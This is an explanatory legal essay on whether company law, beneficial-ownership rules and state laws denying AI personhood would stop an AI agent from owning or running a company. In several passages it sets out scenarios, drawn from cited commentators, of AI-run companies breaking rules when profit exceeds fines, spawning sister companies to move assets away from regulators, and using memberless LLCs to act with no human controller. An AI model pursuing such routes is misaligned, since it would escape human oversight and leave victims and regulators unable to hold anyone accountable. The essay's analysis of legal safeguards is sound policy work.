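# Legal limits on hidden or non-human control of companies, and whether they would stop an AI system

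## What it means for an AI system to own or direct a company

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own land, employ people, borrow money and buy other companies in its own name. Humans have always made these decisions for it, and company law is based on the assumption that they do. The same assumption underlies the rules that make companies disclose their owners, and merger review, in which a competition authority examines an acquisition, usually before it completes. All three depend on finding a human behind the company, because a human can answer questions, pay damages, be banned from running companies and go to prison.

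AI agents make the assumption less reliable. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal, such as buying, hiring or signing, without step-by-step human instruction. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) mentions a draft Delaware bill that would let such agents manage companies and an Argentine proposal for a non-human corporation. Even without a new law, an agent may make a company's decisions while humans hold its shares and official positions. Here, an AI-directed company means one whose decisions an AI system actually makes, regardless of who is named on the register.

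### The company as a legal person

A legal person is anything the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Living human beings are legal persons, and lawyers call them natural persons to distinguish them from companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic authority, *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), in which Britain's House of Lords held that a registered company is a person separate from its members. If a bakery company signs a lease, the company owes the rent, and the landlord cannot normally take the house of the baker who owns the company, a protection called limited liability.

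A company acts through its board and officers. They can be personally liable for what they do, so responsibility, as Blycha and colleagues put it, stays tethered to identifiable humans. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on the evolution of legal personality, similarly argues that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders.

No legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person, according to Blycha and colleagues. The nearest exceptions are the Marshall Islands and Wyoming, which recognise "decentralised autonomous organisations" (bodies that run partly on software) but not any autonomous system inside them. When Air Canada argued, in effect, that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, a Canadian tribunal called the argument remarkable and held the airline responsible.

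An AI system cannot currently hold shares in its own name. It can "own" a firm only in a looser sense, by directing a company that holds property, which may include all the shares of another company.

### Who decides what in a corporation and in an LLC

A corporation's owners, its shareholders, elect the directors, who as a board run the business or supervise the executives who run it. In Delaware, for example, where many of the largest American corporations register, the *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, but doesn't require directors to own shares. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause, though there are exceptions for companies that divide their boards into classes or use cumulative voting.

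Stockholders have no right to manage a company's business from day to day, according to the law textbook at Open Casebook. Even a sole shareholder, who can replace the whole board, cannot sign a supply contract for the company merely as a shareholder. Some major transactions need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval, as Delaware's official guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains, and the directors owe the corporation and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care.

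A limited liability company, or LLC, is a more flexible American form. Its owners are called "members", and most of its internal rules come from a contract among them, the operating agreement, which in Delaware may be oral or implied. Under Delaware's provision on *Management of limited liability company* (2022), unless the members agree otherwise, they manage the company themselves, with votes weighted by their shares of the profits and decisions made by more than 50 per cent. The agreement may instead have a manager run the company.

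That manager need not be human. The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines a manager as a "person", and its list of persons includes human beings, partnerships, trusts, corporations and other LLCs. A Delaware LLC therefore has no position that only a human may fill, while a Delaware corporation has at least one.

### Title, office and control in fact

In most small businesses, the same people hold title, office and control in fact. Title is legal ownership of the shares or membership interests. Office is a formal appointment as director or manager. Control in fact is the actual power to decide what the company does. A baker who owns the bakery company, is its only director and sets the price of bread has all three, so there is no need to distinguish them in that case.

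One person can easily own a company while another controls it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global anti-money-laundering standards, warns in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023) that the person with legal title may not be the one who ultimately controls the company. It lists several ways to gain control without a large shareholding: shares with extra votes, a right to appoint most of the senior management, the terms of a loan, or influence over a relative. An ordinary bank loan rarely gives the lender control.

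Suppose a court has banned a man named Karl from running companies after a fraud. He pays an acquaintance, Ana, to hold all the shares of a new haulage company and to serve as its only director, and she does as he tells her. Karl controls the company in fact, though his name appears nowhere. Ana is a nominee, a person who holds shares or an office in name for someone else.

Many nominees are harmless. For example, an investor may put a representative on a company's board, where everyone knows whom that person represents. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) describes the opposite extreme, a pure front with no real knowledge of the company. Its evidence came from thousands of emails to firms that set up companies for clients. Of the firms willing to do business, 14 per cent offered some kind of nominee service unprompted. According to FATF, some nominees sign undated letters of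 resignation in advance, which lets the real controller dismiss them at will, even retroactively. An investigator who finds such a letter has good reason to think that the director does not run the company.

Karl's arrangement shows why the law restricts hidden control. The ban was meant to protect his future creditors, and it no longer does. If he moves stolen money through the haulage company, the police will start with Ana, who may know nothing useful. FATF cites a review of more than 150 cases of large-scale corruption, most of which involved corporate vehicles that concealed the real owner. A tax office cannot connect the company's income with Karl, and a bank that screens customers against a sanctions list will screen the wrong name. Creditors who might have a personal claim against whoever ran the business do not know whom to sue. Hidden control can also mislead a merger authority.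 If Karl openly owns the region's largest haulier and Ana's company offers to buy the second largest, an authority that trusts the paperwork will see a newcomer entering the market, although Karl is about to control both firms.

### When the controller is not human

If an AI agent took Karl's place, there might be no deceit. Ana could be the true owner, keep the profits and approve whatever the agent proposes, while filling in every form honestly, so a registrar looking for false statements would find none. Burri, in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, foresaw a similar situation, in which autonomous systems could prove so useful that managers and board members become complacent and leave the systems in charge in fact.

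Whether Ana has then lost control is debatable. She could switch the agent off tomorrow, so one could fairly say that she still controls the company, but does it badly. The campaign group Tax Justice Network argues in *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025) that a founder with no technical background who merely pays for an AI's services has no actual influence over the company's decisions, and so cannot reasonably count as its controller. By contrast, it says, a person who sets the price below which a program buys gold still controls what happens. The argument about the founder is strong if the founder has no means of overruling the agent, but much weaker if the founder has the means and never uses them.

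The wording of the rules also leaves out AI agents. FATF defines the person behind a nominee as an individual, a group of individuals or a legal person who gives the instructions, and an AI agent is none of these. On a literal reading, a director who obeys an agent has nobody behind her and so is not a nominee, even if she behaves like one. Most company statutes likewise refer to the "person" who manages or controls. A court can avoid this problem by treating the agent as a tool of whoever uses it, roughly as the tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot, but only if it can identify a user.

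Then there are the sanctions. A court can imprison Karl or extend his ban. It can do neither to software, and a ban from office means little to a system that never held one. Blycha and colleagues describe the law as a loop in which a person acts, bears the consequence and behaves differently next time. A corporation's loop closes because its acts pass through humans who can lose their money, their jobs or their right to be directors. An AI agent's loop stays open, since a penalty that falls on some responsible human afterwards has no demonstrated effect on what the agent does next. (They are promoting a registry design of their own as the remedy, but the diagnosis does not depend on it.)

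That leaves only the company to punish. Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, whose study Markovic reported, argue that a company run by software faces a fine or dissolution at worst, and so can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. In a hypothetical case where a breach earns $1 million and the authorities catch one breach in five, the fine would have to exceed $5 million to make the breach unprofitable on average. A company with only $3 million could not pay that, and limited liability normally prevents the authorities from collecting the rest from its owners. A human in charge would also have to consider the risk of prison, which does not depend on how much money the company has.

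Andres Knobel, a researcher at Tax Justice Network, raised the same worry in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) and added that an AI agent might create hundreds of companies, each with its own limited liability.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more hopeful about fines. An AI agent with goals needs resources to pursue them, above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If a company holds those resources, they argue, the agents that manage it will avoid unlawful acts that put the resources at risk, whether or not the agents feel anything or care about the law. On this basis, they propose a special kind of company with AI managers and identifiable human owners. Their reasoning works only if the assets stay where a court can reach them. Hoel and Aguirre instead imagine thousands of sister companies that pass assets among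 themselves as soon as a regulator goes after one of them. Both accounts are predictions, and which one proves right will probably depend on how easily companies can move their assets.

Victims of an AI-directed company are in a somewhat better position than prosecutors. Markovic notes that since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. This helps victims when the developer or a user is solvent, but if the only user is the company, the claim is worth no more than the company's assets.

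### Two companies and one purchase

The same invented companies, and one invented deal, will serve to test every rule.

Company A is a Delaware corporation with $40 million in yearly sales and one shareholder, a human who is also its sole director. An AI agent makes the company's decisions, and the human approves all of them without reading them. The human holds both title and office, and the company's papers are accurate, so the only doubt is about who has control in fact.

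Company B is an LLC whose operating agreement gives management to an AI agent. It has no human members left, and no human holds office in it. An examiner may doubt whether the agent can lawfully be the manager, or even whether the company still exists, since the Delaware Code describes an LLC as having "1 or more members".

In the test purchase, Company A offers $200 million for all the shares of a competitor with $300 million in yearly sales. The price is five times Company A's yearly sales, and the competitor's sales are more than seven times Company A's. Company A would almost certainly have to borrow, so a lender would ask who controls it, as would the merger authority. In a variant, Company B makes the offer.

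### The checks in the order a company meets them

The later checks rely on the earlier ones. A bank may consult the company register, and a merger authority starts with the buyer's own account of who controls it, so an early mistake can go uncorrected until the purchase.

1. **Formation.** A registrar receives the founding documents and enters the company in the register. The legal question is who or what may own a company, and whether a human must be among the owners. FATF observes that a number of registries act as passive repositories and do not check what they receive.
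2. **Ownership disclosure.** Many countries require the company to name its beneficial owner, broadly the human who ultimately owns or controls it, and its bank will usually ask as well. Somebody then has to find out whether the answer is true.
3. **Appointment of directors.** The shareholders elect a board, or an operating agreement names a manager, and the law sets out who is eligible.
4. **Conduct of the board.** Once the directors are in office, a court, a regulator or an unhappy shareholder may ask whether they really make the decisions that the law assigns to them.
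5. **Acquisition.** When the company sets out to buy another, a competition authority may examine what the deal would do to the market and who the buyer is.

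## Deciding whether an AI system can own a company, or a company can have no human owner

When someone registers a new company, the registrar has to decide whether each named owner can legally own anything, and whether the law requires at least one of them to be human. The law is clear almost everywhere that an AI system cannot own shares. It is less clear, at least in parts of the United States, whether a company can continue with no human owner. The second question matters more, because an AI agent that could run a company with no owner would not need shares.

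### Who or what can hold shares

Only a legal person can hold shares, and an AI system is not one, so a registrar can refuse to enter an AI system as a shareholder. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, found only one possible exception, Saudi Arabia's 2017 announcement at a technology conference that it had given citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. The government never published a document to support the announcement, which was probably a publicity stunt. Liebman also cites a 2025 ruling in which an American federal appeals court refused to let an AI system hold the copyright in a work it had generated, because the system was not an "author" under the Copyright Act.

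The concept of a legal person allows this to change. Under the dominant theory, which Liebman calls the orthodox one, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, which already includes companies, municipalities and ships. A legislature could add AI systems. In the United States, where judges also develop the law from case to case, a court might conceivably do the same. Some states have passed exclusion laws to prevent that. These statutes declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons, and sometimes also that they cannot own property or hold company office.

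### The four exclusion laws in force

Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a guest commentary that opposes them. The commentary describes the laws enacted in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as such bans, but the wording of only two supports that description.

Idaho was the first state to deny AI legal personhood. Its governor signed the bill on 31 March 2022 and it took effect on 1 July, before the release of ChatGPT, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). AI was almost an afterthought, since the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, said the farming industry had raised the subject with her because it feared legal rights for animals. Under the Idaho Code's *Section 5-346* (2023), AI is one of several things, including nonhuman animals and "environmental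 elements", that "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".

A second sentence preserves the legal personhood of corporations and other business entities that Idaho law recognised before 1 July 2022. The first draft lacked this sentence and denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects" without qualification. Read literally, that could have excluded humans, who are animals, and perhaps companies too. At a committee hearing on the corrected bill, Senator Michelle Stennett asked why the state should recognise corporations as nonhuman persons but refuse all others. Nichols replied only that the bill would not interfere with corporations. This exchange is the most important part of the bill's history for judging an AI-directed company, because such a company is a corporation or an LLC like any other.

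Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to AI or "recognize legal personhood in" it. The same ban covers a long list of other things, including weather, plants and astronomical objects. A Utah registrar who entered an AI system as the member of an LLC would be breaking this law.

The other two statutes are definitions. North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a prohibition so broad that it covered corporations. Legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes, which, as Liebman points out, doesn't forbid anyone to grant personhood. Tennessee's law dates from 28 April 2026. According to the summary on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849*, it provides that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, an algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type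 of machine. Its sponsors had wanted a broader law. Their press release, the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), mentioned robots that companies had appointed as chief executives. The original text also defined "natural person" as a living member of the human species, but the state Senate replaced that text with the single definition on 6 April, according to LegiList's bill-tracking page, *SB 837*.

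Under Tennessee's definition, statutes that allow a "person" to own a share or manage an LLC do not allow an AI system to do so. A later statute could still give AI systems a particular right by naming them. For now, registrars in the four states are in the same position as those in the other 46, because AI systems had no right to own anything before these laws either. AI Frontiers accepts that the laws have little immediate effect beyond stopping judges from changing the legal position.

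### The bills in Ohio and Missouri

Two bills, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* and the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 859*, go much further, in nearly identical language. Both would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. No AI system could serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in a similar role, and any purported appointment would be void. The law would not recognise an AI system as able to own, control or hold title to property, including land, financial accounts and digital assets. Neither bill was among the four laws that AI Frontiers counted as enacted on 1 September 2026.

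Both bills also have a rule for assets that an AI system generates or manages. In Ohio's version, these "shall be attributed to the person responsible" for the system's development, deployment or operation. Neither bill requires the responsible party to be human. Ohio defines "person" to include any entity with legal personhood, and Missouri's bill refers to humans or "legally recognized organizations". If an LLC operates the AI system, the LLC is a responsible person, and the rule attributes to the LLC assets that it already owned.

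Both bills also fail to say whose claim takes priority when one firm develops an AI system, a second deploys it and a third operates it. Read literally, they could let the laboratory that trained a model claim the earnings of every business that uses it, which is very unlikely to be what the sponsors want.

### The argument that an LLC can outlast its members

All these texts concern whether an AI system can own a company, but under a well-known argument about American LLCs, it would not need to. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, first published this reading of the LLC statutes in 2014 and defends it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). On this reading, some states allow an LLC to go on existing with no members, under an operating agreement that gives legal effect to software's decisions. The LLC would own the property and make the contracts, and no human inside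 it would have any say. The software would own nothing and would not be a legal person.

The reading relies partly on freedom of contract. Delaware's LLC statute, for example, has a policy of giving operating agreements the "maximum effect". The argument is that if an agreement can tie a company's prices to a published index, it can also tie the company's decisions to a program's output, provided that a court can verify what the output was. Bayern, Burri and colleagues, in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle. The program does not need to be intelligent, so a simple one that rents out online storage and pays its own suppliers would qualify as readily as an advanced AI agent.

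The other support is the rule on what happens when the last member dies or leaves. Florida, Washington, Wyoming and other states have based their statutes on a model text, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. By default, an LLC under that act dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. New York allows 180 days. A company's own agreement can replace either rule. New York's statute refers to any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", and Bayern reads the uniform act in the same way. Virginia's statute sets no default period. Several statutes also let lawyers create an LLC before it has any member and keep it "on the shelf" until a client needs one, so these statutes already allow an LLC to exist without members.

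Dissolution also does not end a company at once. A dissolved LLC must first be wound up, which means collecting what others owe it, selling its assets and paying its debts. This may take years, and the LLC can still sue and be sued during that time. Bayern concludes that even an LLC that had overrun its time limit would remain a legal person for a while. But the uniform act also provides for dissolution by a court and by state administrators, and the founders cannot exclude either by agreement.

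### Whether a court would accept the result

Matthew Scherer, whose objections the 2019 essay was written to answer, thinks the courts would refuse. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading an LLC that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. The statute also gives management to members or managers and refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that legislators wanted humans in ultimate control. Scherer also argues that a company consisting only of software would be absurd, and that courts avoid interpreting statutes in ways that produce absurd results.

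Bayern's argument is the stronger one on the statutory text. The New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a separate section of the same statute sets out when an LLC with no members dissolves. That section would be pointless if the loss of the last member ended the LLC by definition. The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades and American statutes often use "his or her" for parties that may be corporations.

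It doesn't follow that the grace period can last forever. A window of 90 or 180 days seems meant to give an heir or a creditor time to find a new member. Permission to extend it, for example during a slow inheritance case, does not obviously include permission to remove the time limit altogether. Bayern and colleagues come close to conceding this when they observe that using transitional rules this way would indefinitely preserve a state of affairs that was meant to be temporary. A judge who wanted to reject the memberless company would probably start with this argument, which doesn't require calling the result absurd.

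Bayern's best practical argument is that by the time anyone objects to a robot's control of an LLC, the company's transactions may be hard to undo. Suppose the LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company and go to court. It is unclear what wrong they have suffered, or whether, if the court dissolves the company, the seller would get the house back and also keep the money. An online business might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected, and a judge would be reluctant to disturb them.

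This argument is persuasive against the neighbours, but much less so against an unpaid creditor or the state, both of whom could easily show an interest in the matter. A court could also dissolve the company without undoing the purchase. The company would then sell the house and pay its creditors. It would be unclear who should receive the surplus, since the company would have no member to claim it.

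Another objection is that the law must always leave some human with power inside a company. Bayern replies that current law doesn't. An operating agreement may require so much consent for any change that the members become "powerless figureheads", and courts rarely use their power to dissolve a deadlocked company. A member may itself be a company, and companies can even own one another, so requiring a company to have a member doesn't amount to requiring a human. An LLC run by software could also still be sued, regulated and dissolved from outside. This is convincing as a description of American law, but it is a weaker reason for accepting memberless companies, because a lawmaker who learned that humans can be members in name only might just as well decide to strengthen their position.

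Bayern also draws on history. Lawyers once regarded the single-member company as a dubious loophole, but it is now ordinary, and courts may well be as flexible again. The comparison is limited because the one-person company still had a person in it whom a court could question, fine or imprison.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the statutes and finds it alarming. LoPucki argues that companies with no human controller would prosper first in crime and terrorism, where software has the greatest advantage over people because it is harder for the police to catch and cannot be punished. A company would give the software an identity, allowing it to trade and build up wealth without revealing that it was software. The software could also form more companies and put other algorithms in charge of them.

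These 2018 predictions concern what such companies might do, so they do not show whether the law allows those companies to exist. A court might still give the predictions weight. Bayern argues that judges would need a substantive reason to reject a memberless LLC, and the danger of a company that cannot be punished is such a reason.

### Company law in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

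LoPucki also claims more broadly that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of company in most countries. The 2017 study of German, Swiss and British law by Bayern and colleagues gives some grounds for doubt. It describes several ways a company might lose its owners, but most of the forms it covers would still need a human in office.

German lawyers have argued about ownerless companies since 1915. A GmbH, the German counterpart of an LLC, can lose its only member if, for example, the owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Some scholars think any act that leaves a GmbH without members is void, while others think such a company could last indefinitely. The prevailing opinion is that it may exist for a transitional period before it dissolves. One of the main objections to letting it last longer has been that a company without members has no decision-making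 body, and Bayern and colleagues observe that an autonomous system could serve as that body. But the system could not be the managing director, because German law reserves that post for humans.

Swiss law rules out the ownerless stock corporation because a corporation cannot vote its own shares, so if it owned all of them, nobody could vote at the annual meeting. A Swiss foundation never has members. It is a fund dedicated to a purpose, such as maintaining a public garden. A foundation that ran a useful online service might be lawful, but one that ran software purely for the software's own sake might not be, because it would benefit nobody. Either would need human trustees, and the government would supervise it permanently.

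The closest British equivalent to the American argument involves the limited liability partnership (LLP). An LLP must have two members, but these may be companies, and no rule automatically ends the partnership if both leave at once. The routine duty to file accounts would do more to stop an ownerless LLP than this membership rule. According to the study, an LLP without members would probably be unstable because members have to authenticate its accounts. The filings would stop, and the registrar could eventually strike the partnership off.

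| Form | Can it exist with no owner or member? | Must a human hold office? |
|---|---|---|
| LLC under the US uniform act | For 90 days by default; Bayern argues that the agreement can extend this | No |
| New York LLC | For 180 days by default; the agreement can set another period | No |
| German GmbH | For a transitional period, on the prevailing view | Yes, as managing director |
| Swiss stock corporation | No | Yes, at least one director |
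| Swiss foundation | Yes, it never has members | Yes, at least three trustees |
| UK limited liability partnership | In theory, until a creditor or the registrar acts | No |

An ordinary British company also needs at least one human director. LoPucki's claim therefore fits American LLCs and British LLPs far better than it fits corporations, unless "control" includes cases where a human director does whatever the software proposes.

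### Why one permissive state could be enough

A single American state could make the memberless LLC available in all the others, even if they rejected it. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state that formed a company governs its relations with its owners and managers, wherever it does business. Bayern cites a 2005 decision in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that only the law of the state of incorporation governs such questions. The rule is sensible in ordinary cases, because a retailer with shops in thirty states could not function if each state decided differently who sat on its board.

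Suppose a court in one state has accepted that an LLC can exist without members, and a memberless LLC from that state rents an office in Ohio. An Ohio judge deciding whether the LLC exists and who can act for it will normally look to the law of its home state, even if Ohio's own law is stricter.

LoPucki thinks competition for registrations makes this worse. American states earn money by registering companies, so they have a reason to offer the rules founders want, and a company that dislikes new rules can move its registration elsewhere. LoPucki concludes that it is virtually impossible for any single government to regulate algorithmic control of companies. That is probably too strong, because no state has yet advertised ownerless LLCs to attract registrations, and a federal law would bind all fifty states.

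Countries can compete in the same way. In 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for companies run by AI agents in which human shareholders would be optional, as described in The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). The bill met resistance, and in August the government agreed that such companies must have a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

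The internal affairs rule does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders, so the state where an LLC trades can still tax it, license it and hear claims against it. It is also debatable whether control by an AI system is an internal affair. LoPucki argues that company law determines who can inhabit a company, what the public can learn about it and how well governments can police it, and these things plainly affect outsiders. A strict state could use that argument to put its own policy ahead of the home state's law. It would have a stronger case if it had a statute that mentioned companies run by AI systems, but none of the four exclusion laws mentions them.

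### What an exclusion law does when the company is the owner

If an LLC from another state, run entirely by an AI agent, bought a warehouse in Idaho, the deed would name the LLC as the buyer. Idaho's ban on granting personhood to AI systems would not apply, because nobody would be asking the state to do that, and the sentence in the law that preserves business entities supports accepting the sale. The definitions in North Dakota and Tennessee lead to the same result, because they exclude the software from the word "person" but still include the company. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the exclusion laws do not address companies run by non-persons, and suggests that such a company could provide useful evidence on whether AI agents respond to legal incentives.

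Idaho's ban on AI personhood does not cover corporations that operate through AI, because a state can consistently deny that software is a person while accepting that a company is one. Linda Halsey, a legal scholar whom Liebman cites, considered the two positions contradictory and in 2024 urged Idaho to repeal the ban, since the state already accepts the personhood of such corporations.

Without clearer instructions from a legislature, courts are unlikely to read a ban on AI personhood as a ban on recognising an LLC that has no members and no human manager. That reading would require them to look through the company to whatever runs it, and they have treated companies as separate from the people behind them since *Salomon*. An official might still argue that such an LLC is arguably nothing more than the AI system, so recognising the company means recognising the AI. Utah's wording supports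 this argument best, because it forbids public bodies to "recognize" personhood in AI as well as to grant it. Idaho's preserving sentence is an obstacle to the argument, at least for the kinds of company that existed there before July 2022, but it would not protect a new kind of company designed for AI systems.

The Ohio and Missouri bills are clearer. They would void the appointment of an AI system as manager, leaving a memberless LLC with nobody entitled to act for it. Neither bill specifies what should happen next, or whether contracts the AI system has already made would remain valid. It is also unclear whether Ohio could void an appointment inside a company from another state. The Ohio bill refers to "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", but the internal affairs rule favors the law of the company's home state, and a court would have to choose between them.

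Both bills also identify situations in which a court could set aside a company's limited liability (known as "piercing the corporate veil"), for instance where someone deliberately gave the company too little money to pay for the harm its AI system might cause. This would help victims seek compensation from a parent company or an investor. If an LLC has neither, victims would have to seek it from the company's own assets or, if the system was defective, from its developer.

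### Whether states should pass exclusion laws now

Supporters of exclusion laws mainly want to keep humans answerable for what AI systems do. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) recommends treating AI as a tool that people administer and applying the ordinary law on defective products. If an AI system were a legal person, the firm that deployed it might try to shift the blame onto it. Supporters also worry that a capable AI system that could own property in its own name might accumulate great wealth, and that one company could create any number of new legal persons because software is easy to copy. Some sponsors have religious reasons too. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, has appealed to the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God.

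The AI Frontiers commentary treats several of these worries as serious but calls the laws premature. Like Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, it argues that the threat of losing resources might keep an AI agent within the law, and a ban on personhood would rule out that possibility before anyone had tested it. It does not propose personhood for today's language models, and it favors narrower rules, such as a ban on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. Rhee (2025), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, goes further and argues that AI systems with legal personhood would create value as managers, though only in private firms that are not corporations.

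The objection that it is too early to legislate is strongest against the Ohio and Missouri bills' declaration that no AI system is sentient. Scientists disagree about that, and the declaration adds nothing to the rules on owning property or holding company office. The objection is weaker against a law like Tennessee's, which a later legislature could change with a one-sentence amendment. Waiting is also risky, because taking property away from AI systems would be much harder than never allowing them to hold it.

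Both sides may be overestimating how well these laws protect against the danger that supporters fear most. AI Frontiers notes that a sufficiently powerful AI system might accumulate wealth without any legal status. The obvious way to do this is through a company, and the four laws in force don't prevent it.

### Applying the ownership rules to Company A and Company B

Company A passes this check in every state because its one shareholder is human and the AI agent owns nothing. The ban in Idaho and the definition in Tennessee therefore don't affect it.

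The Ohio and Missouri bills would have little effect on Company A. They provide that an AI system shall not "serve as" a manager, and one could argue that an agent does so when its every proposal is approved unread. But the only stated consequence is that a purported appointment is void, and Company A never appointed the agent to anything. A separate clause would require whoever controls an AI system to supervise it properly if it could affect people's welfare or property. A shareholder-director who approves everything unread would not be supervising it properly, and the company might have to pay for resulting harm, but it would keep its owner and its right to buy other companies.

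Company B's status depends on its home state, its operating agreement and when its last member left. Suppose its home state follows the uniform act's standard rule. If the last member left two months ago, Company B still exists and has about a month to admit another. If the member left a year ago and the agreement has no provision for extending that period, Company B has dissolved and should be winding up its affairs. Bayern and colleagues leave open how far a company in that phase may make new contracts, but buying a competitor for $200 million would be very hard to describe as winding up. If the agreement gives the company unlimited time to admit a new member, the outcome depends on whether a court would accept Bayern's reading, and no ruling that Bayern cites settles the point.

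A registrar might go on listing Company B as an ordinary LLC long after its last member had gone. Under the uniform act, the founding document contains little more than the company's name, its address and an agent for receiving legal papers, and the operating agreement stays private. To find out whether Company B still had members, the seller in the test purchase, and any bank that lent the money, would have to ask for the agreement and a list of members. They would have good reason to ask, since a buyer that has already dissolved may be unable to complete the deal. Many would walk away out of caution, though no rule on ownership clearly requires them to.

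If Company B still exists in law, its lack of a human owner does not prevent it from holding the competitor's shares. A company with no owner would then own the competitor, and none of the four exclusion laws would give an official clear grounds to object.

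## Finding the human who owns or controls a company

A registrar who knows that a company exists, and that its listed owners may lawfully hold its shares, still does not know who is behind it. The listed owner may be another company or a nominee. Beneficial-ownership rules require somebody, usually the company or its bank, to work through a series of questions until they reach the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company. (American securities law gives the term "beneficial owner" a separate meaning, which matters for buyers of listed shares.)

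### Three questions in a fixed order

FATF, the global standard-setter, accepts only a natural person as a beneficial owner. If a holding company owns the shares, the examiner has to ask who owns the holding company, and so on up the chain. FATF's recommendations for banks put the questions in this order:

1. Does any human have a controlling ownership interest? Countries usually set a threshold, most often 25 per cent.
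2. If nobody does, or if the bank doubts that the large shareholders are really in charge, does any human control the company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the board?
3. If neither question produces a name, which human holds the position of senior managing official? This is normally the chief executive.

Suppose five siblings each own 20 per cent of a restaurant company, so none of them reaches 25 per cent. If an agreement lets the eldest choose most of the directors, the eldest is the beneficial owner under the second question. If there is no such agreement and no sibling dominates the others, the bank records the chief executive, who may own no shares.

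Recording the chief executive only gives the bank and the police a human to contact. It does not mean that anyone has found an owner. The EU's new regulation makes this explicit by listing such officials separately from beneficial owners.

The order also affects how thoroughly an examiner searches. Under FATF's sequence, a bank that finds a shareholder who owns 100 per cent of the company can stop there unless it has reason for doubt. The EU regulation requires a search for control by other means even when there is a large shareholder, and the American statute also covers ownership and control in parallel.

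### The American, European and British rules

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, the main American disclosure law, required companies to name their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that works against money laundering. The U.S. Code's *Beneficial ownership information reporting requirements* defines a beneficial owner as an individual who exercises "substantial control" over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. The definition excludes nominees who act for another individual, ordinary employees, people whose only interest is a right to inherit, and most creditors. For each owner, a company had to give a name, date of birth, address and the number of a passport or similar document.

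About 32 million companies had to file under the rule that took effect in January 2024, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz). Court orders interrupted the rule within a year, and in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies. FinCEN's final rule, in force since 14 August 2026, permanently exempts them. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state, about 20,000 in all, still have to file. They report only owners who are not "US persons" (broadly, citizens and residents), so a foreign company whose owners are all US persons files a report that names no owner. FinCEN also plans to go through its database once and delete the information it already holds on American companies and people.

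The EU is moving the other way. Its anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, replaces differing national definitions of a beneficial owner with one. A beneficial owner is any human who holds 25 per cent or more of a company's shares, votes or other ownership interest, or who controls the company by other means. Companies must report their beneficial owners to a national register within 28 days of being created and within 28 days of any change. Journalists, campaigners and people about to do business with a company can consult the register if they show a legitimate interest. EU law once gave everybody access, but the EU's Court of Justice struck that down in 2022 as too great an interference with privacy.

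Anyone can search the UK's register of people with significant control for free. A person qualifies by holding more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, by having the right to appoint or remove most of the board, or by having "significant influence or control" in some other way. Someone with exactly 25 per cent qualifies in the EU and the United States, but would have to meet another of these tests in the UK.

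| | United States | European Union, from July 2027 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 25% or more, or substantial control | 25% or more, or control by other means | More than 25%, power over most board seats, or significant influence or control |
| Who files | Foreign companies registered in a US state, about owners who are not US persons | Companies generally, to a national register | Companies generally, to Companies House, the company registry |
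| Who may see the data | Law enforcement and other authorised agencies; banks, if the company consents | Authorities, banks and others who must check customers, and people with a legitimate interest | Anyone, except for details such as home addresses |
| Penalty | For wilful breaches, up to $500 a day, plus a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison or both | Each member state sets its own | A fine, up to two years in prison, or both |
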